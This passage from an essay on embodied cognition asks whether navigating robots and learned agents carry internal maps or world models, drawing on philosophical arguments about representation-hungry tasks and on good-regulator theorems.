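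Unlike a probe, the transplant shows that agents of this design can use information about a building's layout. It does not show which part of the memory holds the layout, because the researchers copied the whole memory.

They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the first agent's path, using the agent's final memory. The drawn and actual plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent had never touched the second wall, so some of this detail must have come from what the decoder had learned about buildings in general.

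The agents' memories depended on what was useful for reaching the goal. Another decoder estimated where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and it was less accurate for detours where the agent had gone off and come back. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget these detours, which would also help explain the second agent's shortcuts. A more direct test would be to give agents different goals in the same building and compare their memories. If the conclusion is right, these maps are closer to the partial, task-specific models that Brooks allowed than to Shakey's general list of facts.

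The simulation made the task easier than it would be for a physical robot. The agents' movements and position readings had no errors, whereas Toto relied on unreliable sonar and rough estimates of its position. The agents also started each trip with an empty memory, so the experiment does not show whether they could maintain a map for days.

### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence that a sighted agent formed a detailed map. On the overlap measure, a decoder scored 40.1% with the agent's memory, slightly below the 42.9% it scored with an untrained network's memory. On a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space, it scored higher with the agent's memory, at 61.8% against 53.1%. The researchers suggest that agents form maps only when the task has no easier solution. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a graph of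 places, and use its camera for the details.

Later work gives some support to the idea that good sensors reduce the need for a map. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), a recurrent agent with rich visual input seemed to rely more on searching for the goal by sight. Its paths from different starting points converged less often than those of an agent that had developed habitual routes past landmarks.

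Other agents do seem to form spatial representations. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent on randomly generated mazes, with only occasional rewards. The agent took nearly optimal paths through new mazes, and disturbing the most informative parts of its activity made it navigate much worse. This suggests the agent uses those parts, though not necessarily as a map.

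What researchers decode also matters. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that a probe could recover an agent's position relative to a fixed origin from its recurrent state, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. This could help an agent return to a place, but its own positions are not a map of the obstacles around it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that decode a coarse map of a grid from the activity of a language model, not a robot. On 11-by-11 grids, a neural-network probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. Either the model encodes the grid in a complicated way, or the more powerful probe constructs part of the map itself.

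### Where explicit maps still help

Engineers can train one network to turn sensor readings directly into actions, or build a system with a separate map that other programs use. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that single networks have to learn mapping implicitly and often do worse in complex real settings than in structured indoor ones. Some teams have therefore added explicit mapping to their real-world robots.

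A map can be more useful when a robot is moving fast. In *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (2025), a robot moving through narrow passages at 3 m/s failed to get round a sharp corner when it had only a map of its immediate surroundings. With a predicted map of the space beyond, it approached the corner at a better angle and made the turn. Across passages of different widths, the predictions improved performance by 36% on average. Brooks's advice to keep sensing the world is less useful here, because the robot may sense what is round the corner too late to take a wider line.

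Exploration seems to depend less on a detailed map. *FrontierNet* (2025) describes a system that uses camera images to find frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. The system could still explore six indoor scenes without a dense 3D map, and removing the map mainly affected how it planned paths. Even this "map-free" version had some memory, because it kept a record of the positions it had visited. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) found that larger maps generally helped a policy that chose goals across the whole map, but not one that headed for nearby frontiers.

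Several recent designs combine a map with learned control. *MG-Nav* (2025) plans over a sparse graph of remembered places and uses a local policy to move between them, an arrangement much like Toto's. In *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), a legged robot's memory is a grid of cells, and the robot updates only the cells around its estimated position. The memory and the walking policy are trained together, with an extra task of reconstructing a maze's layout to help the memory retain useful spatial information. In this design, engineers provide the map's form and the network learns what to store in it. This makes long-range memory easier to learn, but we can't infer from it whether an ordinary network would have formed a map without this help.

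### Navigation and the line between skill and cognition

In *Imagination and Situated Cognition*, Stein (1991) distinguishes robotics, which deals with the immediately present world, from cognition, which deals with things that are remote in space, time or some other way. On this view, Toto's trips to distant landmarks are cognitive, even though the robot has no language and does no abstract reasoning.

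A robot can reach some hidden goals without a map, so the distinction between visible and hidden goals fits only some of the evidence. A Bug algorithm can reach a hidden goal using the goal's coordinates, the robot's position and one stored distance. The blind agents also received the goal's coordinates at every step. They had to remember the building's layout, but this mainly helped them find shorter routes. Whether a robot needs a representation therefore depends on what information it receives and how efficient its route has to be.

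Navigation also gives little support to the idea that cognition begins with symbols. Toto's network and the blind agents' memories can guide a robot to places it cannot sense, but neither contains symbols that can be combined. If these tasks count as higher cognition, they support Steels's view that higher cognition needs representations, but they don't settle whether those representations must be symbolic.

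Nobody could send Toto to a place it had not visited, because it had no internal state for such a place. This limit seems important for cognition. Stein extended the robot to overcome it and called the result MetaToto. MetaToto takes a photograph of a floor plan and simulates the sonar and compass readings it would get at each point on the plan. Toto's ordinary exploration behaviours respond to these readings and build the usual network of landmarks. MetaToto can then drive to a real place that it has only "visited" on the plan. If the plan is incomplete or wrong, the robot adds to its network as it explores.

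MetaToto uses an external representation, the floor plan, to form an internal one, with nearly all of Toto's original machinery. This makes the step from skill to cognition look smaller than the division between Steels's two halves might suggest. However, Stein wrote the program that converts lines on the plan into sonar readings, so the robot did not have to learn that a line stands for a wall. She proposed that the same method could work for spoken directions. For example, "the second left" would become a short sonar reading on the left, then a long one, then another short and another long. Someone would still need to supply the link between the words and the readings.

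## Tasks about absent and abstract things

Toto could not set out for a place it had never visited, and most other early behaviour-based robots dealt only with things affecting their sensors at the time. Anti-representationalists hold that the best explanations of cognition use no internal representations. Keijzer notes that their critics usually make two replies. The first is that anti-representationalists attack only complete world models, which are just one kind of representation. The second is that their examples come mainly from movement, while thought, language and memory still need representations. The second reply is the main argument for the second half of Steels's claim.

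### What Kirsh thought concepts add

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Kirsh replied to Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*, which appeared in the same journal volume. He agreed that creatures can do a great deal without thinking, but asked how far they could get without concepts. For Kirsh, an agent has the concept "red" if it can pick out what red apples and red paint have in common and consider whether something else might be red too.

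A jigsaw player doesn't have to plan, because a piece that fits now will not cause trouble later. The player only has to look for the right feature, such as an oddly shaped corner. Similarly, a robot might find doors by looking for a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the right arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the type of door doesn't change.

Perception tuned to a task is not enough when the present scene does not determine what to do. Kirsh gives the example of making tea for guests. The host has to provide enough water, cups and biscuits for everyone, and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. Simple control systems could then handle the pouring and stirring. His other examples include predicting what people will do, guarding against a danger that is not yet in view, following a new recipe and working out how many sheets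 of paper are needed to wrap a parcel.

Kirsh argues that representations, and concepts in particular, help with perception, learning and control. A robot that retraces its steps sees each landmark from the other side, so an image stored on the way out will not match, and it needs a record that does not depend on its viewpoint. A robot that finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle has learned nothing about picking up coffee cups. A description based on a few properties that matter for grasping would apply to both cans and cups.

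Kirsh's argument about control concerns competing desires. A simple robot could open the refrigerator and take whatever meets its strongest need. But Kirsh would skip an unpleasant breakfast to get a voucher for a five-course lunch, which means weighing food in front of him against a meal that does not exist yet. Concepts also let people take advice. If Kirsh hears that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, he expects to see someone on crutches, so he can recognise the friend from a distance.

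Brooks thought that consulting organised memories would take too long for most actions. Kirsh points out that speakers choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, so using concepts can be fast.

Kirsh's arguments about perception and learning hold up less well today than his others. He compared concepts with hand-built circuits and enormous look-up tables, but a trained neural network is neither, and it may learn what cans and cups have in common without anyone specifying it. He also grants that the representations a robot needs for grasping, such as an object's centre of mass, are not concepts. His examples of advice and planning are stronger because the robot cannot sense the facts that determine what it should do. Even so, they do not show that it needs symbols. Kirsh concludes that a household robot would have to use symbolic representations at least sometimes, but he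 allows that a system might combine concepts without separate internal tokens for them.

### Clark and Toribio's argument

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave this kind of objection a more exact form in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). On Facchin's reconstruction, their argument has four steps:

1. The machines that anti-representationalists cite, such as Brooks's robots, do tasks for which the surroundings supply usable signals.
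2. In some other tasks, the thing the agent is dealing with sends no signal that could steer its behaviour directly.
3. People and animals succeed at these tasks, so they must have the information they need.
4. The information does not come from the thing itself, so it seems, at first sight, that an internal representation must supply it.

Clark and Toribio call the tasks in step 2 representation-hungry. They use "representation" in Haugeland's sense of a stand-in. They conclude that success with robots like Brooks's does not justify rejecting representations in general. They accept that somebody might one day explain these tasks without representations, and they do not claim to have proved that representations are necessary.

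A task is representation-hungry if its target is either absent or abstract. An *absent* target, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, sends the agent no signal it can use. Numbers also count as absent, such as the number 3 when someone is solving x² = 9, although most people would call them abstract. An *abstract* target sends signals, but they are too varied or too mixed up with others to steer action directly. For example, the Pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing like one another, and nothing in their appearance marks them as his.

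Clark and Toribio's main animal example is the macaque. A high-ranking female's support often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has ended. It seems they must remember who groomed whom and have some representation of the social hierarchy.

Representation-hungry tasks can be physical as well as intellectual. Buying beans for tomorrow's coffee is one, although it consists of walking round a supermarket and picking up a bag. Another is a blind robot lifting its foot over a stair it has not yet touched. In contrast, describing a vase on the table uses language, which Steels counts as higher cognition, but the vase is in plain view. The argument therefore supports Steels only where higher cognition is about absent or abstract things. That includes planning and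 remembering past events, but perhaps not every conversation.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, the philosophers Degenaar and Myin ask whether a thing's absence is enough to make representation necessary. They imagine a woman who has to walk round a sideboard in her hallway. One day someone removes it, but the lights are off, so she takes the same curved path as before. If she did not need a representation to avoid the sideboard when it was there, she does not need one to take the same path now that it is gone.

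This shows that absence alone is not enough to require representations. However, the woman is not coping with an absent thing. She is following an old habit and would do the same whether or not the sideboard was there. Degenaar and Myin anticipate this objection and offer mental imagery as a better example. If seeing something consists of exploring it with the eyes, without building an inner picture, then imagining it might be a partial repeat of that exploration. People do make similar eye movements when they imagine an object and when they look at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. On this account, imagery involves representations only if perception does.

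Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, replies that imagery is only one way of thinking about absent things, and that the account gives no indication of how people deliberate about the future. He also finds it unclear how anyone could re-enact direct perception, since direct perception seems to require that the thing perceived be present.

For abstract targets, Clark argued that a system must bring the varied signals together in one common internal state, which represents the property they share. Degenaar and Myin compare this with a piece of iron that can be moved by pushing it, blowing on it or using a magnet. All three causes have the same effect, but the iron's movement represents none of them. They are right that producing a common state is not enough for representation. The state would more plausibly represent the Pope's belongings if the system could use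 it when none of them was in sight, for instance to work out what to pack for his next journey.

The two philosophers also warn against a circular defence of the argument. Someone might define any ability to deal with absent things as representational, then infer that the internal states behind it must be representations. No finding about the brain could count against such a claim. According to Facchin, Ramsey saw a similar problem with describing the tasks as "thinking" and "reasoning". If these words already imply representation, the conclusion follows trivially.

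Facchin does not think Clark and Toribio made this mistake. They define the tasks by the signals available to the agent, and they say only that representations seem necessary at first sight. In his view, Degenaar and Myin, along with the philosopher Farid Zahnoun, mistake an empirical challenge for a claim of strict necessity. Schlosser also reads the argument modestly, as a case for representations because no other plausible explanation is available. This reading avoids the circularity, but the argument is then only as strong as the search for alternatives, and it cannot show that higher cognition without representations is impossible.

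Schlosser carries out part of that search himself, using the example of a plan to take a holiday sometime in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Habit does not explain how people carry out such a plan, because they may never have taken a holiday like it. They also do not keep repeating their original deliberation. Someone who gets up early to catch the plane does not have to go over the reasons for travelling again.

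A simple intention, such as to invite a friend to dinner when you next see her, might be just a disposition to speak when she appears. Schlosser argues that the holiday plan is too vague for this, since no particular actions correspond to it until the person has planned further. An opponent could reply that the plan is a disposition to start looking at flights and beaches. But that disposition would have to produce different actions depending on prices, dates and earlier bookings, while still leading to the same holiday, so it would serve much of the function of a stand-in.

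### Responding to possibilities for action

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to explain these tasks without internal representations. They begin with affordances, the possibilities for action that an agent's surroundings offer, such as a chair to sit on. They argue that higher cognition develops gradually from skilled responses to affordances and differs mainly in involving possibilities further away in space and time. On their account, planning is an activity that people carry out over hours or days in surroundings shaped by shared practices, rather than reasoning inside the head. They also hold that our ancestors never needed to build and store internal representations.

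Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, discuss a person who acts in relation to beer while seeing only the refrigerator. The refrigerator can guide the person because beer and refrigerators regularly occur together. *Metastable attunement and real-life skilled behavior* describes architects who respond to affordances for a building that does not exist yet, partly by switching between ways of visualising the design.

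The refrigerator example works only while the regularity holds. Suppose two housemates are standing in front of a closed refrigerator, and one of them drank the last beer the night before. That housemate goes to the shop, while the other opens the door. The refrigerator looks the same to both, so they must act differently because drinking the last beer changed something in one of them. One could call this a change in that person's skills, but it guides behaviour according to a fact that neither housemate can currently sense, and it would mislead that person if someone had since restocked the shelf. It therefore fits Kiverstein and Rietveld's own account of a representation as a state that stands in for something in its absence and can be wrong about it.

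Kiverstein and Rietveld distinguish living things, which continually produce and maintain themselves, from machines such as thermostats and computers, whose goals come from a designer. They write that such machines have to rely on internal representations and programmed goals because they have no purposes of their own. If that is right, people might plan without representations while robots could not. The thermostat is an odd example to support this, though, since it works well without representing anything absent.

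### Facchin's appeal to the surroundings

Facchin finds a hidden assumption in step 4. Even if a thing sends no usable signal, something else nearby may carry information about it, so the step works only if the surroundings generally lack this information too. Facchin calls this assumption the informational unavailability presupposition and argues that it is false.

He imagines Benedetta, who is flying to Milan for the first time and wants to see the cathedral. When she lands at Malpensa airport, the cathedral is some 60 km away and no signal from it reaches her. As this is her first visit, she cannot have a remembered map of the route either. She follows signs to the train, takes the metro three stops to Duomo, climbs the stairs and finds the cathedral in front of her. She can get all the directions she needs from the signs, the metro maps, her phone and passers-by.

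Facchin gives many more examples. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks people have asked for, so that they don't have to remember the list. Sudoku players write possible numbers in the corners of the squares. Several species of wasp use a chemical to mark places they have already searched. Some robots without any memory store can even learn to solve fairly complex mazes, because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they will need at the next turn.

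These cases show that agents often need to remember much less than we might expect. But every passenger at Malpensa sees the same signs, and someone visiting a friend in the suburbs would follow different ones from Benedetta. The signs show her how to get to the cathedral, but not that she wants to go there. Facchin considers a similar question, why she follows the signs to the metro and not to the toilets. He replies that this question is about how her brain works, whereas he claims only that the information she needs is available. That is a fair reply about the route, but her surroundings don't include information about her destination unless she has written it down or entered it in her phone.

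Most of his human examples also depend on external representations, such as signs, maps and written numbers. Like the chalk marks that could lead a robot back to its cup, these do not count against Steels's view.

Facchin suggests a simpler explanation for the macaques' behaviour too. Monkeys with close ties tend to spend time in the same places, and signs of dominance are sometimes so clear that untrained people can recognise them. A macaque might therefore just associate certain monkeys with the high-ranking female. Researchers who compare animal minds normally prefer such explanations until the evidence rules them out. But if the female is out of sight when a fight is about to start, the macaque still needs to retain the association, which again raises the question of whether that association is a stand-in.

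Facchin's case is stronger for abstract targets. In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski trained neural networks to distinguish undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. The task looks representation-hungry because no obvious feature of the echo separates the two, but Facchin reports that a network with no layers between input and output could do it with high accuracy. Such a network only adds up weighted inputs, so it has no intermediate activity that could represent anything. He also denies that the weights are representations, because they stay fixed while the network is running and do not match particular things in the world one to one.

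The mines were therefore not abstract for this network in Clark and Toribio's sense, since a weighted sum of the echo was enough to identify them. Whether a target is abstract depends on what a system can detect, which researchers may not know until they test it. Absent targets are different because, if the sensor readings are the same wherever yesterday's cup is, no combination of them will reveal its location.

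### A cup in one of eight cupboards

Facchin admits that his approach has trouble with some cases, such as dreaming and recalling an event when nothing in the surroundings has triggered the memory. He sets these aside as exceptions because he denies only that information is *generally* unavailable. But anti-representationalists, as he describes them, claim that no cognitive process involves representations, so Clark and Toribio need only some cases in which the information really is missing to challenge that claim. Facchin has reduced the number of such cases, but some remain.

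Suppose a robot watches someone put a cup in one of eight identical cupboards, chosen at random, and close the door. Overnight, experimenters carry the robot to a fixed starting point, so its position gives no clue to where the cup is. The doors are unmarked, and the robot cannot ask anyone or consult a computer elsewhere. In the morning, someone asks the robot for the cup and lets it open one cupboard.

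The robot can no longer observe the cup's location, so without an internal record of it, the robot will pick the right cupboard one time in eight on average. To pick correctly every time, it needs at least eight distinguishable internal states, one for each cupboard, or log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of information. Theorems about agents with long-range goals extend this reasoning much further.

The argument shows that something inside the robot must vary with the cup's location. An anti-representationalist could still say that this is only a disposition to make a certain series of movements when someone asks for the cup. To test this, experimenters could start the robot from a different place each morning or block its usual route, so that a fixed series of movements would take it to the wrong cupboard. If the robot still found the cup, its internal state would be guiding it to a location by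 whatever movements the situation required, with a different state for each possible location. Such a state fits the idea of a stand-in very well. It does not require symbols, because eight levels of activity in a single unit could be enough.

### Do simple robots already meet the challenge?

Facchin has another argument, meant to work even if the surroundings lack the information. He points out that many defenders of representation regard ordinary perception as a response to abstract targets, because the image on the eye is not enough to identify the object. For example, a sphere casts the same image as one twice as big and twice as far away. These defenders also treat the moving body as absent, because signals from it reach the brain too late to control fast movements. On these assumptions, avoiding a chair is already representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio grant that simple robots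 avoid obstacles without representations. Facchin concludes that defenders of representation must admit that anti-representationalists have met the challenge all along.

The argument is a problem for anyone who believes both that all perception and movement need representations and that Brooks's robots had none. Steels does not hold the first view. The argument also depends on equating an easy version of a task with the hard one. Allen steered away from sonar echoes without needing to know how big anything was, so it never had to tell a small, near sphere from a large, distant one, and its success does not show that this can be done without representations.

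A missing signal is also a more severe problem than a late one. A robot can often slow down to allow for late signals from its arm, but it will get no signal from the cup while the cupboards are closed, however long it waits. Success with slightly delayed signals is therefore little evidence that a robot could find the cup without an internal stand-in.

Facchin adds that anti-representationalists have proposed explanations of pretend play, mathematics, imagination and decision-making. These explanations are more relevant than obstacle avoidance. Degenaar and Myin mention one, a model of imagined action that van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager published in 2002. Each explanation would have to either show how an agent's behaviour can depend on a particular absent thing without any internal state that varies with that thing, or give a good reason not to call such a state a representation.

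### Perception without representation, thought with it

Another response is to accept both sides' best examples and attribute them to different systems in the mind. In *Representation*, Salay proposes that people have two such systems. The older one, which we share with many animals, responds quickly and handles perception, instinct and movement without representations. The newer one, which is unique to humans, is slower, uses representations and depends on language.

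Salay writes that when an angry dog barks at her, the dog, her racing heart and her retreat are parts of one experience. She does not compare the dog with remembered dogs and conclude that she should leave. Afterwards, she can describe the dog in words and think about better ways to escape. Salay suggests that language made representational thought possible, rather than developing to express representations people already had.

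This is close to Steels's two-part claim, and it also gives language a central role. Animals without language pose an obvious difficulty because they remember absent things. Scrub jays hide food and later return to it, and experiments suggest that they remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. Salay replies that remembering is a kind of re-experiencing. Since she does not regard experience as representational, she does not regard the jay's memory as representational either. She would call such tasks "experience or memory-hungry" and reserve "representation-hungry" for tasks that require using representations explicitly.

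That preserves her distinction between the two systems, but largely by changing the definition of representation. A jay digging for a hidden worm is in much the same position as the robot with the eight cupboards. The ground looks no different where the worm is buried, and some trace of the earlier event directs the bird to one spot. On the stand-in definition, that trace is a good candidate for an internal representation. Salay could accept every fact about the jay and still not call the trace a representation, so her view is best understood as a claim about a more demanding, symbol-like kind of representation.

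Salay cites experiments in which an animal chooses between a large and a small amount of food and receives the one it did not choose. The animal gets more food by picking the small amount, but the sight of the larger one is hard to resist. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys do better when the experimenters replace the food with tokens that the animals have learned to associate with it. She takes this to show the advantage of representations that lack the emotional pull of the things they stand for.

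The experiments suggest that tokens help, but the tokens are in front of the animal, so they are external representations. The animals also have no language, which makes the experiments awkward support for a theory that ties representational thought to language. The results best fit Steels's idea that physical symbols can improve thinking before anyone has internal versions of them.

Degenaar and Myin suggest that people could acquire advanced thinking skills through exposure to words and other public symbols, then use those skills without any representations, external or internal. They say they have not developed the idea. They would still need to explain how someone silently working through a problem keeps track of the steps already taken without written notes or an internal representation of the earlier results.

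A two-system view also needs to explain how the systems work together. Schlosser describes a guitarist who begins by attending to each finger, later only has to intend to play a chord, and eventually just intends to play a tune that contains it. If the intention is a representation and the finger skill is not, something must still connect the thought of the tune with the right movements. A common answer in cognitive science, as Schlosser describes it, is that the skill also contains representations, which are stored motor programs that specify goals for the movements. A defender of the two-system view could say instead that the intention merely triggers the skill, as a spoken request might trigger one of Herbert's behaviours. That seems plausible for a single chord, but it is harder to accept when the guitarist has to adapt the fingering to a tune that has just been described in words.

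## Theorems on when an agent must carry a model

The cupboard argument applies to robots of any design, but it covers only one task. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that any agent that does well enough across a wide class of tasks must carry a model of its surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the best-known attempt to prove that an agent must carry a model, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their sense, a regulator is anything that controls an outcome despite disturbances, such as a hunter shooting at a pheasant that may fly past at any angle and in any wind. They concluded that making a model is "compulsory" for a regulator, and that the brain must therefore form models of its environment.

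Their proof is short. The system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes are as predictable as they can be. Now imagine a successful regulator that sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring one of the two responses, so it was not as successful as possible after all. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. The simplest successful regulator has one fixed response to each state:

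r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its responses mirror the system's states through the rule h. This is a very weak sense of "model", since the rule is a reactive policy, the kind of control that was supposed to do without models. The rule even allows the same response to every state, so a robot that always lifts its feet 12 cm could count as a model of the ground. Their measure of success is also odd, because it depends only on how predictable the outcomes are. If the only outcomes are hit and miss, a hunter who always misses gets a perfect score.

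*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes more exactly what Conant and Ashby proved. A regulator that is optimal and free of unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses a response, but it need not work out the state internally. The post also gives a modified theorem, with a condition under which the regulator must build an internal model.

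Simple robots conflict with the title of the 1970 paper but not with its proof, which requires little more than regular responses to whatever affects the machine. A robot tortoise that steers towards a lamp has no obvious model, but it responds in this regular way, as do the many similar machines built by researchers in artificial life.

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, explains that a controller can cancel a whole class of disturbances exactly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. It needs an oscillator to cancel a regular oscillation, and an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors, to cancel a constant disturbance. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the room temperature keeps swinging around the target. With an integrator,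 the total grows until the heating exactly balances the heat escaping from the room, then stays constant. The total therefore depends on the heat loss, even though no sensor measures it. The principle is strongest for linear systems that do not change over time, and it applies only to exact control. A thermostat that is allowed to be a degree off does not need an integrator, and most robot skills also tolerate small errors.

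Ruffini's own theorem drops the requirement of exact control. It compares records of the outcome with the regulator switched on and switched off, measuring each by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. If the regulator makes the record simpler by Δ bits, an explanation in which the regulator and the world share less than Δ bits of information becomes roughly half as probable with each bit of shortfall. The conclusion is probabilistic, and "model" here means only shared information, so even the on/off thermostat counts as having one.

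### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including the apparent counterexamples, by changing what it means to have a model. Under their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change sensibly as new sensor readings arrive.

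For example, suppose a thermostat has two internal states, on and off. The room warms one degree a minute while the thermostat is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. At 22 degrees the sensor signals "hot" and the thermostat switches off. At 19 degrees the sensor signals "cold" and the thermostat switches on. If the thermostat starts on at 20 degrees, the room stays between 19 and 22.

An observer can record that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees when the thermostat is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 when it is off. The observer can then treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. This belief changes as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at one of those temperatures, heated it for a minute and then received the signal "hot" would conclude that it was now at 22. The belief that goes with "off", that the room is at 20, 21 or 22, is consistent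 with this conclusion but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way.

The construction works for any agent and environment that change in discrete steps without randomness. The observer chooses a set of acceptable situations, and the agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which the situation stays acceptable forever. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

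Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs depend as much on the observer as on the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is and which combinations to list, and another observer may decide differently. The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs about a case change with each clue.

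This explains how the tortoise can satisfy a good regulator theorem without anything like Shakey's list. It also means that the theorem cannot settle the dispute about robots, because Brooks could accept it and reply that his robots' models are close to the doorstop's. Bickhard would add that such beliefs are representations only for the observer. Virgo and colleagues do not share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should begin by building a model.

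### A model recovered from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) credit Brooks with the idea that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without learning explicit representations of the world. They accept that agents trained without an explicit model have largely supported this idea, but ask whether such agents end up with a predictive world model anyway, meaning enough information to predict the consequences of their actions.

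They do not accept the 1970 theorem as an answer, since a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy it. Their own definition uses the true probability P that taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′. An agent has a world model if its policy determines an estimate of this probability for every s, a and s′, within a known margin of error.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent has at least two actions available and observes the state completely. It is given a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal structure or how it learned.

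A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that no engineer is around.

Theorem 1 is that an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

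|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n, which must be greater than 1, is the depth of the goals the agent can handle, or the number of subgoals in the longest series. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent achieves it at least 60% of the time.

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, so δ is 0. The error is then at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 with goals of depth 51, and at most 0.01 with goals of depth 5,001. Even a poor agent, with δ at 0.9, has an error of at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 may have an error of 0.02, so it might have no information about that event.

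*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example of how an agent's choices can reveal probabilities. The agent starts at 0 in a row of five positions numbered −2 to 2. It can try to move left or right, and it stays put if the attempt fails. A successful move left from −2 or right from 2 returns it to 0. The agent's goal is to reach either end and then be at 0 on the next step.

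The agent can take as long as it likes to reach an end, but then has only one chance to jump back. If moves to the left succeed 90% of the time and moves to the right 60%, always going left achieves the goal with probability 0.9 and always going right with probability 0.6, so the best agent goes left. Someone who knows that the agent is good at such goals, but not how reliable either move is, can therefore infer from its choice that moves to the left are at least as reliable as moves to the right.

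A single choice reveals only which move is better, so Richens and colleagues use a series of bets to recover the actual probabilities. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is either to press the green button and then get the door open *at most* k times in ten pushes, or to press the red button and then get it open *more than* k times. The button it presses first commits it to one side of the bet.

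When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so the robot should press red. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it should press green. An observer who sees only the robot's first move for each value of k can find the switch at 7 out of 10 and infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. Each push adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and the depth of 51 in the calculation above corresponds to 25 pushes. The bound includes δ because a less competent robot may switch at a slightly wrong value.

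A designer could have wired an agent to go left on Cifuentes's row, so that choice alone is weak evidence of a model. Good choices across a series of bets about every action in every state are much harder to explain unless the agent's policy somehow reflects the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error.

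| Depth setting of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee any accuracy, but the estimates were good for the well-trained agents. Going beyond a depth of 50 barely helped, probably because the agents' information was by then limiting the accuracy. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimates made by simply counting the results would typically have a similar error.

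However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model. The test shows that the method can recover such a model from choices alone, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would form one.

### Immediate goals, and why they are not the same as skill

Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose the goal is to have the light on at the next step. Button A works 90% of the time and button B 60%, so the best agent presses A. It would also press A if the rates were 20% and 10%, so we can infer from its choice which button is better, but not how well either works.

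The proof uses the extreme case, an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any pattern of choices is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are. Therefore, no method can narrow down any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal for immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs only a table of the best action for each state and goal, not a world model in the sense of Theorem 1.

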